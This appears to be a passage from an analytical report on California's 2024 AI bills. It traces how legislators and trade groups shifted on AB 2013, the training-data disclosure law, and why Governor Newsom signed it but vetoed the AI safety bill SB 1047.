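Everyone in the last column was a Republican, but the party was not united against the bill. In May, nine Assembly Republicans did not vote and one, Marie Waldron, voted aye. Scott Wilk, a Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, supported it in June.

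The official history records 38 ayes on the Senate floor, but the Assembly's concurrence analysis lists 39 senators as voting aye and only Dave Min as not voting. A late vote or a clerical error could explain the difference, which did not affect the result. If 38 is correct, one of the 39 names is wrong, so there is a slight chance that Roger Niello, who is on the list, did not vote aye.

### Who changed their votes

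Eight Assembly members voted against AB 2013 in May, and none did in August. One of the eight, Vince Fong, had left for Congress by then. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for August 27 lists 77 members as present, including the other seven, and two as absent because of illness. Since 75 members voted aye, at least five of those seven must have switched to supporting the bill. At least 15 of the 17 Republicans present must also have voted for it, compared with one in May.

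Unanimous votes are common at the end of a session, when members get through dozens of bills a day. Six of the first eight bills on which the Assembly voted to concur that day drew no opposition. But Republicans were still willing to vote no, and all seven of the remaining May opponents voted against another of those eight, AB 2257, a local government bill. That they did not vote against AB 2013 therefore probably means they no longer objected to it much.

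Joe Patterson's position is harder to explain. He welcomed the amendments proposed in committee but did not vote there on April 30. The Assembly adopted the amendments, but he voted against the bill on May 20.

### Whether the August amendments won over opponents

The August 19 amendments, which limited the bill to generative AI and reduced the detail developers had to provide, most likely explain these changes. Niello's votes are the best evidence among the legislators' because he voted both before and after those amendments. He opposed the June version and, if the list of 39 is right, supported the August one. The Assembly members never voted on the June version, so they could have been responding to either round of Senate amendments.

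Most of the outside groups opposing the bill also seem to have dropped their opposition in August. The number of listed opponents fell from eleven on June 28, after the June amendments, to three on August 20, the day after the last ones. Along with CalChamber and the banking, insurance and land title groups, the list no longer included the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, or the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for large technology companies.

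The bill's narrower scope does not easily explain why the Computer & Communications Industry Association dropped off the list, since some of its members build the generative AI that the bill still covered. The association may have cared more about the reduced detail, or it may have decided that the bill would pass.

Neither the groups nor the legislators gave a reason for changing position in the legislative analyses. The legislators may have been following the groups. A Republican who opposed AB 2013 because CalChamber did would have had little reason to keep opposing it once CalChamber stopped, whatever the new text required. The amendments probably caused much of the change, but the evidence is mostly that the change followed them.

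The bill already had 56 votes in the Assembly, so the Senate did not need to win these people over to pass it. Doing so meant that AB 2013 reached the governor with no recorded noes in its final votes and far fewer groups on record against it.

### Three weeks on the governor's desk

The Legislature sent AB 2013 to Newsom on September 5, and he had until the end of the month to act. On September 24, six organizations released a letter urging him to sign, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024), which was one of them. The others were the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Music Publishers Association, the Dataset Providers Alliance and IGGY Ventures.

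Only the Transparency Coalition had been on the Senate's August list of supporters. The letter added organizations with a direct financial interest in training data. Some represented writers, performers and music publishers whose work developers may use, and one, the Dataset Providers Alliance, represented companies that license data to developers. But the passages that the Transparency Coalition highlighted did not mention payment. In them, the organizations argued that AB 2013 balanced innovation with privacy, gave developers clear guidance, and sensibly exempted systems for national security and defense.

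Newsom signed the bill four days later, on Saturday, September 28. There is no sign that the letter influenced him, and he does not appear to have published a reason for signing. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), released the next day, has one line on AB 2013, which describes the bill's requirements without evaluating them.

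A governor has less need to explain a signature than a veto, because signing is the usual outcome. Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he acted on that year, about 16%, and signed the rest, according to *Governor's Final Actions* (2024), a summary by CASBO, California's association of school business officials.

AB 2013 also gave Newsom no budgetary reason for a veto. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal, Recess Journal No. 28* (2024) prints his messages on the fourteen Assembly bills he vetoed on September 28. Four contain the same paragraph about the need for discipline over spending not included in the budget. AB 2013 was a nonfiscal bill, so he was unlikely to raise that objection to it.

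### The veto of SB 1047

On September 29, the day after he signed AB 2013, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It aimed to stop people from using the most powerful AI models to cause "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

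In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected first that the bill regulated models based on their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

His second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

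Newsom supported safety regulation in principle. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also wrote that the state had a role in managing national security risks from AI. The same day, his office announced that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and two other experts would help the state develop guardrails for AI.

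### How the two bills compared

| | AB 2013 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a summary of training data | Adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, submit safety plans and be able to shut models down |
| Who had to comply | Developers of generative AI for the public, whatever their size | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine tune, and suppliers of the computing power |
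| New state body | None | Board of Frontier Models |
| Penalties | None named | Liability, with the attorney general as enforcer |
| Opponents at the end | Three trade associations | OpenAI, CalChamber and many others in Silicon Valley |
| Last Assembly vote | 75–0 | 41–9, as first reported |
| Newsom's decision | Signed September 28 | Vetoed September 29 |

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the 41–9 count, which may not be final because Assembly members can sometimes change their votes after a roll call. Even so, SB 1047 was clearly much more divisive than AB 2013. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records Irwin as present on August 28, the day of that vote, but how she voted on SB 1047 is unconfirmed. The list of senators who voted for AB 2013 includes Wiener.

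AB 2013 would have passed Newsom's first test, since it applies to small models as well as large ones, but done badly on the second, because apart from a few exemptions it takes no account of how people use a system. CalChamber's coalition had asked legislators to limit AB 2013 to high-risk AI, using much the same reasoning that Newsom later applied to SB 1047.

Newsom could still have signed AB 2013 without contradicting himself, because a poorly targeted rule does more harm when it is strict. AB 2013 only requires the maker of a birthday card program to write a web page, while SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties and possible liability on the developer of a large model even if customers used it only for trivial tasks.

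### Why Newsom signed one and vetoed the other

Newsom's other decisions that month do not support a general rule that he preferred disclosure to safety duties, though he may have. On September 29, his office announced that he had signed 17 generative AI bills in the previous 30 days, but its release listed 18. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also gives 18. Several of the bills went well beyond disclosure. SB 926 made it a crime to create and distribute certain realistic fake sexual images of a real person. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and SB 1120 restricted how health insurers use AI to decide on care.

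Newsom also vetoed some disclosure bills. On September 28, he vetoed AB 2095 because of the possible cost to small newspapers. The bill would have required newspapers to make sure their legal notices also appeared on a statewide website. The next day, he vetoed AB 2058, which would have required devices that measure things like heartbeat to come with a warning if they worked less well for people of a certain age, sex or skin color. He thought it was unclear which products the bill covered.

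A narrower version of the theory is more convincing. Judging by the descriptions in the release, only two of the 18 bills, AB 2013 and SB 942, were aimed specifically at companies that develop generative AI, and both are about transparency. SB 942 requires developers to mark AI-generated content and provide tools for identifying it. Most of the stricter laws regulated what people, platforms or insurers did with AI and did not restrict how developers built their models.

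Newsom's next major decision on AI safety fits this pattern. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the most advanced AI companies to report their safety protocols and the greatest risks their technologies pose, and it strengthens whistleblower protections, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law built on recommendations from a report Newsom had called for. SB 53 also focuses on the leading developers, even though Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. This suggests that he objected to SB 1047 at least as much because of what it demanded of developers as because of which developers it covered.

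Industry pressure is another possible explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and CalChamber thanked Newsom for the veto, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by three groups that had backed the bill (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

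But Newsom signed AB 2013 even though TechNet and Chamber of Progress still opposed it, so he did not simply do what the technology industry wanted. His decisions do match what CalChamber seems to have wanted by the end, since it was no longer listed as an opponent of AB 2013 and it opposed SB 1047. CalChamber's gratitude for the veto is weak evidence that CalChamber caused it. If industry pressure shaped the fate of AB 2013, it probably did so in the Legislature, where amendments removed much of what businesses disliked before the bill reached Newsom.

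The simplest explanation is that Newsom judged two very different bills separately. His veto message does not mention AB 2013, and nothing he published presents one bill as an alternative to the other. A governor who signed five of every six bills was likely to sign a low-cost disclosure bill with no recorded noes in its final votes, while SB 1047 would have needed his active support against some of the state's most important companies. Industry may still have influenced the veto, because companies fought SB 1047 so hard over the same demands that made it so different from AB 2013.
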